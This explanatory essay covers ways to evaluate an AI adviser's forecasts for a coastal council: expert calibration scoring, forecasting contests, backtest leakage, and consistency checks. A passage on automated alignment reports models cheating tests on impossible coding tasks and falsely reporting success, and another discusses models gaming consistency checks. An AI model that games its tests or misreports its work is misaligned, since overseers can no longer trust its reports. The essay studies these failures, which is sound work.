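Most experts are poorly calibrated when tested on questions with known answers. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications of this test from 2006 to March 2015, most of which used about ten such questions. Only 87 of the 320 experts (27%) had a calibration score above 0.05, and more than half scored below 0.005. An expert whose stated probabilities were accurate would score below 0.05 only about one time in twenty.

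Credentials don't identify the good experts. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another correlated with years of experience and publications, but not with performance.

One of the 33 studies dealt with a question much like the council's about the wall it might never build. Researchers wanted to know what commercial fishing, sport fishing and other benefits of the Great Lakes would have been worth if ships had never brought in invasive species. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions about actual conditions in 2006, for which official figures came out later. Their calibration scores ranged from less than one in a hundred million to 0.45. An equal-weight combination of their answers scored 0.044, while the performance-weighted combination, which used only two of the nine experts, scored 0.928. The two combinations had similar medians, but the equal-weight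 ranges were about a third wider. Because the seed questions tested only judgments about the lakes as they were, the researchers had to assume that experts who did well on them could also judge what the lakes would have been like without the invasive species.

Performance weighting beat equal weighting on calibration in 26 of the 33 studies, on information in 32 and on the product of the two in 31. These comparisons are "in-sample", meaning that the same seed questions were used to set the weights and score the result, which favours performance weighting.

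Asking experts for ranges also improves single best guesses. In a later set of 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues compared ways of getting one number from a panel. Averaging the experts' medians typically gave an error 1.46 times as large as combining their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Most of the gain therefore came from using the ranges, and the rest from weighting the experts by performance.

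### The dispute over cross-validation

A fairer test would compare the combinations on the target questions, but none of the 33 studies has observed answers to those. Researchers instead hold back some of the seed questions, set the weights with the rest, and test the combination on the ones they held back.

In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen did this one seed at a time for 14 studies. Performance weighting did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng then found a significant advantage for it in 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the work to 40.

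Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weighting. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, repeat his example, which uses a simpler weighting rule. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, and a coin lands heads five times and tails five times. The experts earn equal weight, so their combined forecast for heads is 50%. If the analyst holds back one tail, the remaining tosses give the first expert four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast then gives tails only a 32% chance, so it does badly on the toss it has to predict. The same happens in reverse if the analyst holds back a head.

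Colson and Cooke instead tried every possible split of the seeds, and based their main result on splits that used 80% of them to set the weights. Performance weighting had the higher product in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later found the same in 42 of 49 studies.

The result depends partly on the size of the split. When only 20% to 40% of the seeds set the weights, performance weighting did better in 19 or 20 of the 33 studies, which is not statistically significant. Cooke and his co-authors have good reason to prefer 80%, because weights based on a few seeds are erratic, but with ten seeds that leaves only two for the test. Cooke has an obvious interest in the outcome, although the team has made the data public.

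In the 49 studies, performance weighting came out ahead of equal weights because its ranges were much narrower. Its average calibration score on the held-back seeds was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54. That combination suits someone who needs a precise estimate, but a council that mostly fears building a wall too low might prefer the wider range that equal weights give.

In a different test, Cooke and colleagues checked whether some experts are really better than others or just did better by chance. They shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If the differences between experts were noise, a real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. The differences are therefore real, though they estimate that in about a fifth of panels they might not be. The test doesn't show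 whether an expert who does well on the seeds will also do well on the target.

### When the seeds share a cause

The calibration score assumes that the seeds are independent, but often they aren't. If the staff ask about next year's water level at ten gauges on the same coast, one unusually stormy winter could push all ten answers above an accurate adviser's median estimates and give that adviser a very poor score.

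Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, corrects for dependence between seed questions by estimating how strongly they move together and using that estimate to calculate an effective number of independent seeds, which replaces N in the formula. In simulations with strong dependence and 100 seeds, the standard method gave 68% of accurate experts a score below 0.05. With ten seeds, a more realistic number, it gave up to 14% of them a score that low.

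Calleo also estimated the dependence between seed questions in three real studies. The 21 seeds in a study of political violence carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. The 18 in a study of terrorism and conflict were equivalent to about 13, and the 20 in a study of oil and economic growth to about 11. These estimates depend on assumptions about how the seeds are related. In the terrorism study, correcting for dependence raised one expert's score from 0.015 to 0.079, but under other reasonable assumptions the score stayed below 0.05.

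If the council's ten seeds provided only as much information as 6.7 independent ones, the adviser's statistic would fall from 10.62 to 7.08 and its score would rise from 0.014 to about 0.07. The score would rise because the evidence against the adviser's answers was weaker, not because the answers were better. Adding more gauges wouldn't help much, because if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them provides more information than about 15 independent ones.

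Many experts still score poorly after the correction. Calleo rescored 45 published studies and found 75% of experts below 0.05 on the standard score. If every set of seed questions is counted as half its actual size, 53% are still below 0.05. The corrected scores also didn't produce better weights in the simulations, where the combined forecasts were about as good as before or slightly worse.

Passing a test on seed questions is weak evidence that an adviser is well calibrated, even when the questions are independent. In Calleo's simulations, a test with 30 independent questions detected an overconfident expert only 65% of the time. That expert gave ranges 65% as wide as they should have been, which means that its "90%" ranges would contain the true answer in about 71% of cases.

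### AI models as the experts

AI models can answer hundreds of seed questions in an afternoon, so long tests are much more practical for them than for people. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 95% ranges on 400 questions about health, personality traits, jobs and pay. Depending on the model and its settings, the ranges contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. Even at 44%, the truth would fall outside the range on five or six questions in a ten-question test, compared with an average of 0.5 for a well-calibrated adviser.

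Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5 was typically off by about 23% of the true value, and its ranges contained the true value 43% of the time. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was typically off by about 90%, and its ranges contained the true value less than 10% of the time. Letting models reason more did not consistently improve their answers, and in a small trial web search made the answers worse overall. Newer models have since replaced these, so the council would need to test its own adviser.

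Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the ranges with a method called conformal prediction, which measures the errors on some of the questions relative to the stated ranges, then widens the remaining ranges to match. Suppose nine-tenths of the errors made by the council's adviser on a long set of seed questions were no larger than the full width of its range. Its range of 20 to 60 centimetres would then become 35 plus or minus 40, or −5 to 75. The method guarantees the right coverage only if the new question resembles those used for the adjustment, and a fifty-year forecast doesn't closely resemble a one-year forecast.

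Lorenz and Fritz ran the Delphi procedure with AI models in every role. Five copies of a model, each with a different professional persona, gave estimates and reasons, another copy summarised them anonymously, and the five then revised their estimates. To check the models' accuracy, the researchers hid some published success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks and had five personas estimate them from the rest in a single round. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation with the true rates was between 0.91 and 0.98, and the average error was about 5 or 6 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' rates gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

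The models' ranges were again too narrow to rely on, and contained the true answer in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The five personas were also less varied than five people. On questions about ransomware, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by only 0.5 points after seeing the summary. The same persona still differed by 4.4 points between two models. A council that wants a second opinion will learn more from another model than from another persona, although different models can share errors too.

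Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, weighted whole models by their performance on seed questions. They used multiple-choice questions from two public benchmarks, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, with a fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds. They based the weights on the logarithm of the probability each model gave to the correct answer, a simpler measure than Cooke's two scores. With seven models of mixed ability, the weighted combination got 87.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, against 83.8% for equal weights. The best single model got 88.0%, so the main benefit on that benchmark was to reduce the influence of weaker models. On MMLU, the combination beat the best model by 94.3% to 93.5%.

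The test only works if the expert doesn't know the answers, and an AI model may have memorised them in training, which is much less of a problem with people. Past facts from a published report are acceptable seed questions for a human expert who doesn't have the report at hand, but with a model, they could end up testing only its memory. Hobor and colleagues reduced this risk by calculating statistics from raw data that didn't appear in published sources in that form. Asking about things that haven't happened yet is safer still.

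### Testing the adviser on sea level

The council's staff could write twenty seed questions with answers due within a year or two. They might ask for the average water level at the harbour gauge, the year's ice loss from Greenland, how much the ground sinks at survey points in the district and the temperature of the coastal water. One stormy winter is less likely to skew the results from this mixture than from questions about gauges alone. The adviser should give its percentiles before any of the figures exist, and the staff should put the same questions to a few oceanographers. If the council can't wait that long to vote, it can use measurements that the city has made but never published.

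The ice sheets are the largest uncertainty, and for them the council can also draw on an expert elicitation published in 2019. Twenty-two specialists gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the ice that Greenland and Antarctica would lose or gain by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, under a low and a high path of warming. The organisers applied the classical model, with 16 seed questions.

The study also gives reason to be cautious about performance weights from small panels. Cooke and colleagues, who count 20 experts in it, recalculated the weights for each of the 560 ways of choosing 13 of the 16 seeds. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to one. In an earlier ice-sheet study, with 10 experts and 11 seeds, equal weights did better than performance weights on held-back seeds. Performance weighting may be better on average, but the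 council couldn't be confident in any particular set of weights, and for sea level it has a good case for equal weights.

Lorenz and Fritz put the questions from the 2019 study to their AI panels. For 2050 on the high path, both models gave a median contribution of about 65 millimetres, while the human median was 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The study appeared before the models' training ended, so their training data may have included its results, but the models' answers didn't simply repeat them. When the researchers added post-2018 ice measurements to the briefing, GPT-5.1's medians fell by a further 11% to 28%.

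Nobody knows yet whether the specialists or the models are closer. But their figures for 2050, about halfway through the council's fifty years, differ by only 55 millimetres, which is small on a wall several metres high. The engineers can ask what it would cost to plan for the larger figure.

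## Whether skill on checkable questions carries over

Suppose the adviser does well on the staff's twenty seed questions. The council would like to conclude that an adviser who is right about water levels and ice loss is probably right about the buyout too. Anyone who relies on a track record makes this step, from questions that someone can check to one that nobody can. It is sound only if several things are true:

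- The adviser predicted the answers and had not already seen them.
- The record is long enough, and its questions independent enough, to rule out luck.
- The recommendation calls for the same skill as the test questions.
- The adviser works the same way when nobody can check the answer, with the same effort and honesty.

More test questions can deal with luck, but they don't help with the last two conditions if they are all of the same kind.

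### How well AI forecasts in late 2026

AI models now have a strong record on questions about the next few months. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest series called FutureEval, which compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is no evidence that either team is better (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

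On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. A lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the true outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did. A lead of 0.26 points means a difference of about a quarter of a percent. Four of the ten professionals outscored every bot, so the best individual forecasters are still human.

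A second comparison supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. The Institute considers market questions a better test of judgement than the ones it generates automatically from data series, because market questions often concern novel, one-off events. But the superforecasters last gave predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

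Each contest question is about an event that happens only once, but all of them have clear answers that arrive soon. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored the bots on 297 questions about events between January and May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that such short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude. Good Judgment is a forecasting firm that competes with AI, so it has an interest in the matter, but its objection is fair for a council making a fifty-year decision.

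Two groups can also have nearly equal averages even when one does better on most questions. In the spring contest, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions they shared with the bots, but the averages were close because the bots often won by larger margins.

### Accuracy depends on the question

An average score is a poor guide to a single question if accuracy varies widely between topics. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models without web search 150 questions from prediction markets, 25 on each of six topics. GPT-5 got 84% right on geopolitics, 56% on finance and 52% on sports. These figures are rough because each topic had only 25 questions, and it is easier to score well on a topic where most answers are "no". The models are also old now.

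When the researchers added up to ten news excerpts to each question, some results improved and others got worse. GPT-4.1 rose from 40% to 68% on finance, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 40% on entertainment. On one question, a model correctly doubted that American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after reading headlines saying they probably would. On another, a model given the news mistook an academic programme called MATS for the Mid-America Trucking Show. An adviser with a good record on short questions could therefore do worse when the council gives it a thick file of reports and press cuttings.

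A model's record on a topic may not apply to a later model either. In the Polymarket study by Li and colleagues, geopolitics was Claude Opus 4.1's best topic, with a Brier score of 0.102, and the later Opus 4.6's worst, with 0.229. There were only 34 geopolitics questions, but both models answered the same ones.

Good forecasters have done badly at predicting progress in AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it solved one. Repeated errors in one direction are harder to attribute to luck than a single miss like this, though some experts Alexander spoke to doubt that there is a special problem with forecasting AI.

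The form of the question matters as well as the topic. Most contest questions are about what will happen, while the council needs to know what would happen if it chose the buyout, and if it chose the wall. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that the models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he consulted expect gradual improvement, but think AI is still behind the best human forecasters on these questions.

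Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose the council asks how many residents will leave the city if it votes for the buyout. Councils are more likely to vote for buyouts after a severe storm, and a severe storm makes people leave anyway. A high forecast could therefore be correct even if the buyout itself caused nobody to leave. The council needs a causal forecast, which compares the two choices with everything else held the same.

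The Institute has identified *Freeciv*, a free strategy game in the style of *Civilization*, as a setting for studying causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see what each choice leads to. This could show how much accuracy a forecaster loses in moving from ordinary questions to causal ones. Applying the result to a real city would require assuming that the loss is similar outside the game.

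### Problems with testing on the past

Waiting for answers is slow, so researchers often use a backtest, asking a model about past events as if they were still to come. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways backtesting can make a forecaster look better than it is.

A backtest can reveal the answer to a question just by including it. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If that question appears in a 2025 backtest, a model can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed yet. Paleka and colleagues found that such questions made up at least 3.8% of one published test set and at least 10% of another. They recommend using only questions that could have been graded by the time of the test, whatever the answer.

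Web search is another source of leaks. Search engines can restrict results by date, but publishers update old pages, and today's ranking reflects what people now find important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

A model may have information about events after its published training cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about later events. But when researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. The date may have been a guess, since press reports in October had already discussed a visit. A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer doesn't later add newer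 information to the model's instructions.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses a simple model to show that even a slight leak can greatly improve a score. If a leak moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from the leak-free probability to the true outcome, it removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the Brier score. Suppose an adviser's leak-free forecast was 60% for something that then happened, for a score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If a vague memory of the news moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.04.

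The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried it on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no model could have seen the answers. They split each set of questions by date, and four of the five models still did significantly better on the older half, which an auditor would normally take as a sign of leakage. The more likely reason is that a model's knowledge goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie prove that a tester cannot distinguish this effect from leakage using scores alone. The tester also needs something like a reliable cutoff date at which to look for a sudden jump in errors, or a second model that is known to be free of leakage and whose knowledge goes out of date at the same rate.

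Two further problems also affect live contests. A model may find human forecasts online and repeat them, which is why Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Copying would not help the council, because no crowd of forecasters has estimated how its buyout will turn out. The top-ranked adviser may also be an overconfident one that won by gambling. If many questions about 2025 depend on who wins the 2024 American election, a forecaster that treats one candidate's victory as certain has a better chance of first place than one that gives honest probabilities.

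### From months to decades

No AI model is old enough to have a long-range record, so the evidence comes from people. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about nuclear proliferation and border changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the topics where specialists had shown no advantage in the short run.

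This modestly supports using short-term results. If the adviser can't beat a well-informed generalist on next year's sea level, the council has little reason to expect an advantage over fifty years. But the researchers chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and even their longest forecasts covered only half of the council's fifty years. Sea level is more like these subjects than the future of a neighbourhood is.

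The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for a connection between short-term accuracy and beliefs about the far future. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2100 and answered questions that would resolve within a few years. They disagreed widely about the far future. AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%.

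In 2025 the Institute scored the short-term questions that had come due. The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall, and individual forecasters' accuracy showed no clear relationship with their estimates of the long-run risks. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

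Without a relationship between short-term scores and estimates for 2100, the scores could not settle the disagreement. Skill may still carry over, because nobody knows yet whose estimates are better. The council could face the same problem if two advisers had equally good records on sea level but one recommended the buyout and the other the wall.

### Judging the advice and judging the adviser

People who want to use AI for AI safety research would also have to rely on work they can't fully check. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes two ways to evaluate such work. Output-focused evaluation examines the work itself, as when the council's engineers go through the adviser's cost figures. Process-focused evaluation examines what produced the work, including how the AI was trained, how it behaves on other tasks and what researchers can see of its internal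 workings. Most real evaluations combine the two.

Using a track record is a form of process-focused evaluation. It is most useful where output-focused evaluation is weakest, because the overseer can rely on what the adviser did in cases that were easier to judge. Carlsmith expects work that aims to improve a single number to be the easiest to judge, and ordinary science to be harder but still manageable, because experiments can prove it wrong. He expects the hardest to be conceptual work, such as philosophy and thinking about the distant future, where people can do little more than think the argument through.

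The council's decision involves all three kinds of question. The wall's construction cost is a numerical question, and how far the water will reach is an ordinary scientific one. How much the loss of a neighbourhood should count against a saving of $100 million is a conceptual question. An AI's good record on the first two kinds is weak evidence of how well it will answer the third.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, are more pessimistic than Carlsmith. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* discusses hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Developers can't reliably grade an AI on such a task, so they may train it on an easier one, the "training proxy", and hope that the skill carries over to the "true task". In the paper's example, the true task is to design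 an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty badly, a model could become excellent at the proxy and learn nothing useful about honesty.

The developers could find out whether the skill has carried over only by grading the true task, and if they could do that, they would have had little need for the proxy. This argument about training also applies to testing. The seed questions are the council's proxy, and however many the adviser answers, the council can't tell from the score how closely skill at seed questions is related to skill at choosing between a wall and a buyout.

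Bowkis and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that an AI will behave the same way when nobody can check it. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes only the mistakes that people notice. Models also behave worse on harder tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The cheating and false reports were easy to catch because the developers knew the tasks were impossible. A council can't tell in advance whether its AI adviser could find an answer to its question.

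### Whether experiments can replace the missing check

Carlsmith thinks researchers can learn a great deal about how AI models generalise from checkable to uncheckable work by studying how the models behave. If an AI isn't deliberately deceiving its overseers, he expects this "behavioral science" to be extremely powerful, even when researchers can see little of the model's internal workings. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers wouldn't need to grade the true task if they understood in enough detail how models generalise. They doubt that anyone has that understanding yet, and suggest experiments that could help to build it.

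Such an experiment needs a task that is hard for the overseer to judge but whose answer the experimenter knows. One option is a task that specialists can grade and other people can't. Researchers train or select models using only what non-specialists can check, then have the specialists grade the rest. Another option is a research problem that someone solved after the model's training data ended. Researchers could repeat this with many pairs of tasks to learn which kinds of skill carry over and how much accuracy drops as the tasks become less alike.

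Some evidence suggests that skill carries over. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 forecasting questions that they generated from news articles. To prevent leaks, they used a fixed archive of dated news instead of web search. The model's calibration improved on new forecasting questions and on standard tests unrelated to forecasting. It had apparently learned something general about how sure to be, but all of those tests had answer keys, so the result doesn't show whether the skill extends to questions that can't be checked.

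In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, each new model will have a better record on checkable questions, but that record will be weaker evidence about its open-ended advice.

The disagreement is about whether uncheckable questions differ from checkable ones in a way that affects the model's answers. If they differ only in that their answers are unavailable, success across a wide range of checkable tasks is good evidence of skill on uncheckable ones, and the council can treat the buyout as one more case. But if training has taught the model to be persuasive wherever nobody can catch its mistakes, no set of checkable tasks will include the errors that matter. Experiments with specialists can partly test for this, because specialists catch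 errors that ordinary reviewers miss, but the experiments can't reveal errors that the specialists also miss.

### A test on past one-off decisions

An overseer can shorten the step by testing the adviser on decisions like the real one, instead of on separate facts. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research projects from after a model's training cutoff, and the same idea works for public decisions. The council's staff could proceed as follows:

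1. List decisions that other cities and agencies made after the model's release date, such as whether to rebuild a bridge, close a hospital or move a road inland. Take them from official minutes, because news reports favour the dramatic cases.
2. Give the adviser the documents that were available on the day of each decision, and turn off web search.
3. Ask for a recommendation, and for forecasts of what would happen under each option by dates that have now passed.
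4. Score the forecasts for the option that was taken, and compare them with the decision-makers' own estimates and with a simple forecast from a reference class.

The staff should choose the cases before looking at how they turned out. As with any track record, they would need about 33 independent cases to tell a good adviser from a poor one. They still wouldn't know how the rejected options would have turned out, but they would learn whether the adviser can read a long, messy file and foresee what follows from a choice. That is much closer to the council's question than predicting next year's reading at the harbour gauge.

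The main limit is time, because the staff can test a model released eight months ago only on decisions with eight months of consequences or less. They could test an older model from the same developer on decisions with several years of consequences, but they would have to assume that the newer model is at least as good. A test over fifty years would require a model trained on nothing written since 1976, which would be too unlike the adviser for its results to be much evidence of the adviser's skill.

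The same cases can also test whether skill on seed questions carries over to decisions. The staff could give both to eight models and check whether the models that do best on the seed questions also make the best forecasts about the decisions. With only eight models, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and models that share training data provide less evidence than eight independent ones. A strong correlation would give the council a reason to trust seed scores for the first year or two of a project. If there were no correlation, the staff should give seed scores little weight outside the sea-level forecast.

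## Testing an adviser's answers for consistency

A track record takes time to build, and it may not apply to the decision the council faces. A consistency check tests whether an adviser's answers to related questions fit together, so it doesn't require a track record. The staff can run one in an afternoon, using questions about the buyout itself, without knowing the correct answers.

### Why a contradiction proves an error

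Suppose the adviser gives a 70% chance that the wall will cost more than $800 million and, in a separate session, a 50% chance that it will cost more than $700 million. Any wall that costs more than $800 million also costs more than $700 million, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. At least one of the answers is wrong, but the staff can't tell which.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing AI models this way when they are better at a task than the people judging them. One of its examples is Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays so far above human level that no person can say whether its evaluation of a position is right. But if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win, so a beginner can see that the evaluation should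 stay the same.

The chess engine Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In a test of 200,000 positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but that fell to 0% after Black played the move Leela recommended.

Large failures were rare, and letting the program search eight times as many positions made them three to seven times rarer. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times more than random sampling. A strong adviser may therefore pass a few checks only because its errors are too rare for so few checks to find.

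### Measuring a contradiction by the profit it offers

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested forecasters with ten checks based on the rules of probability. The simplest is negation, which requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Others involve two or three events.

The conditional check tests whether an adviser's probabilities multiply correctly. Suppose an adviser gives a probability of 0.5 that the national government will pay for part of the buyout, and a probability of 0.4 that, if it does, at least 80% of owners will accept the first offer. The probability of both must then be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so an adviser that gives 0.35 for both has contradicted itself.

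A trader could make money from this contradiction. Treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The trader makes three trades:

- Sell a ticket on "A and B" for 35 cents.
- Buy a ticket on B for 40 cents, with a refund if A doesn't happen.
- Buy four-tenths of a ticket on A for 20 cents.

These trades cost 25 cents overall. If A happens, the part-ticket on A pays 40 cents, and the two tickets involving B cancel out whether or not B happens. If A doesn't happen, the trader gets the 40-cent refund. The profit is 15 cents in every case, which is the gap between 0.35 and 0.2.

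At fixed prices the trader could repeat this forever. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which prices move as the trader buys and sells. Moving the price of an event from p to q earns ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. With a for the probability of A, b for that of B given A, and c for that of both, it is

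−2 ln(√(abc) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c))).

For the council's adviser this is −2 ln(√0.07 + √0.52), or about 0.029. The trader earns it by moving the three prices to 0.543, 0.495 and 0.268, which are consistent with each other. Paleka and colleagues count any score of 0.01 or more as a violation. A forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite scores roughly 0.01.

The same gap gets a higher inconsistency score near certainty. Probabilities of 89% for an event and 1% for its opposite also add up to ten points less than 100%, but they score 0.057. The 89% implies an 11% chance of the opposite, which is very different from 1% when estimating a rare event.

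### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues ran the checks on 15 forecasters built from 2024 models, then compared the violations with the forecasters' Brier scores. They used questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and others generated from news articles. In the table, a correlation near 1 means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

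| Check | What must hold | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same event, same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
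| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Results on the two conditional checks correlated well with accuracy on both sets of questions. The "and-or", "or" and expected-evidence checks had little or no relationship with accuracy, and the negation check was related to it on only one set. Some of these results depend on the measure of consistency. With a second measure, based on statistical tests instead of profits, the correlation for expected evidence on the platform questions rose from 0.20 to 0.77.

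The analysis left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, so it had at most 14 to compare. With 14, a correlation below about 0.53 could easily be due to chance. Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten checks combined. Only the conditional checks clearly add information beyond a general test of ability.

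These correlations compare forecasters, not single answers, so they could help the council choose between two advisers but can't show whether the 80% figure for the buyout is right.

Newer models still give inconsistent answers. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 web search and asked it separately for the probabilities of events and their opposites. Each pair should have added up to 100%, but the total was typically off by about 22 points. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most of the models it tested, on outcomes within the same forecasting question. A model given related outcomes together can easily make its probabilities add up, so the staff should ask each question in a new session.

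Finding a contradiction is easier than repairing it. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. This improves both forecasts if the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

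Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. The revisions improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 9.3% and reduced contradictions by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. So if the council's adviser contradicts itself, the staff will learn more by comparing its reasons for the two answers than by averaging the numbers.

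### How a consistent adviser can be wrong

An adviser that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. A slightly cleverer adviser could pass that too by choosing a probability for each possible future, making them add up to 100%, and calculating all its answers from that list. If the list gave a 99% chance that the sea will fall, the adviser's answers would still pass all ten checks, but nearly everything it told the council about flooding would be wrong.

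Experiments confirm that answers can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. In one of the comparisons by Yuan and colleagues, a language model without special training removed every contradiction it was tested on, but the Brier score got 4% worse. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that replaced its own answers with the trader's corrected prices. This made it more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks.

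A model trained to pass consistency checks might learn to pass them without forecasting any better. A computer science thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), lists this kind of gaming as a disadvantage of the method. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second AI choose the checks that the first is most likely to fail. This would make cheating harder, but a model whose false beliefs were consistent with each other would still pass.

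### Testing the recommendation itself

The staff can also test the adviser's choice between the wall and the buyout. Each test changes one thing and uses a new session:

1. Ask the identical question again.
2. Reword the question without changing its meaning.
3. List the buyout first, then the wall first.
4. Change a fact that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the city.
5. Change a fact that should matter, such as the cost of the wall.

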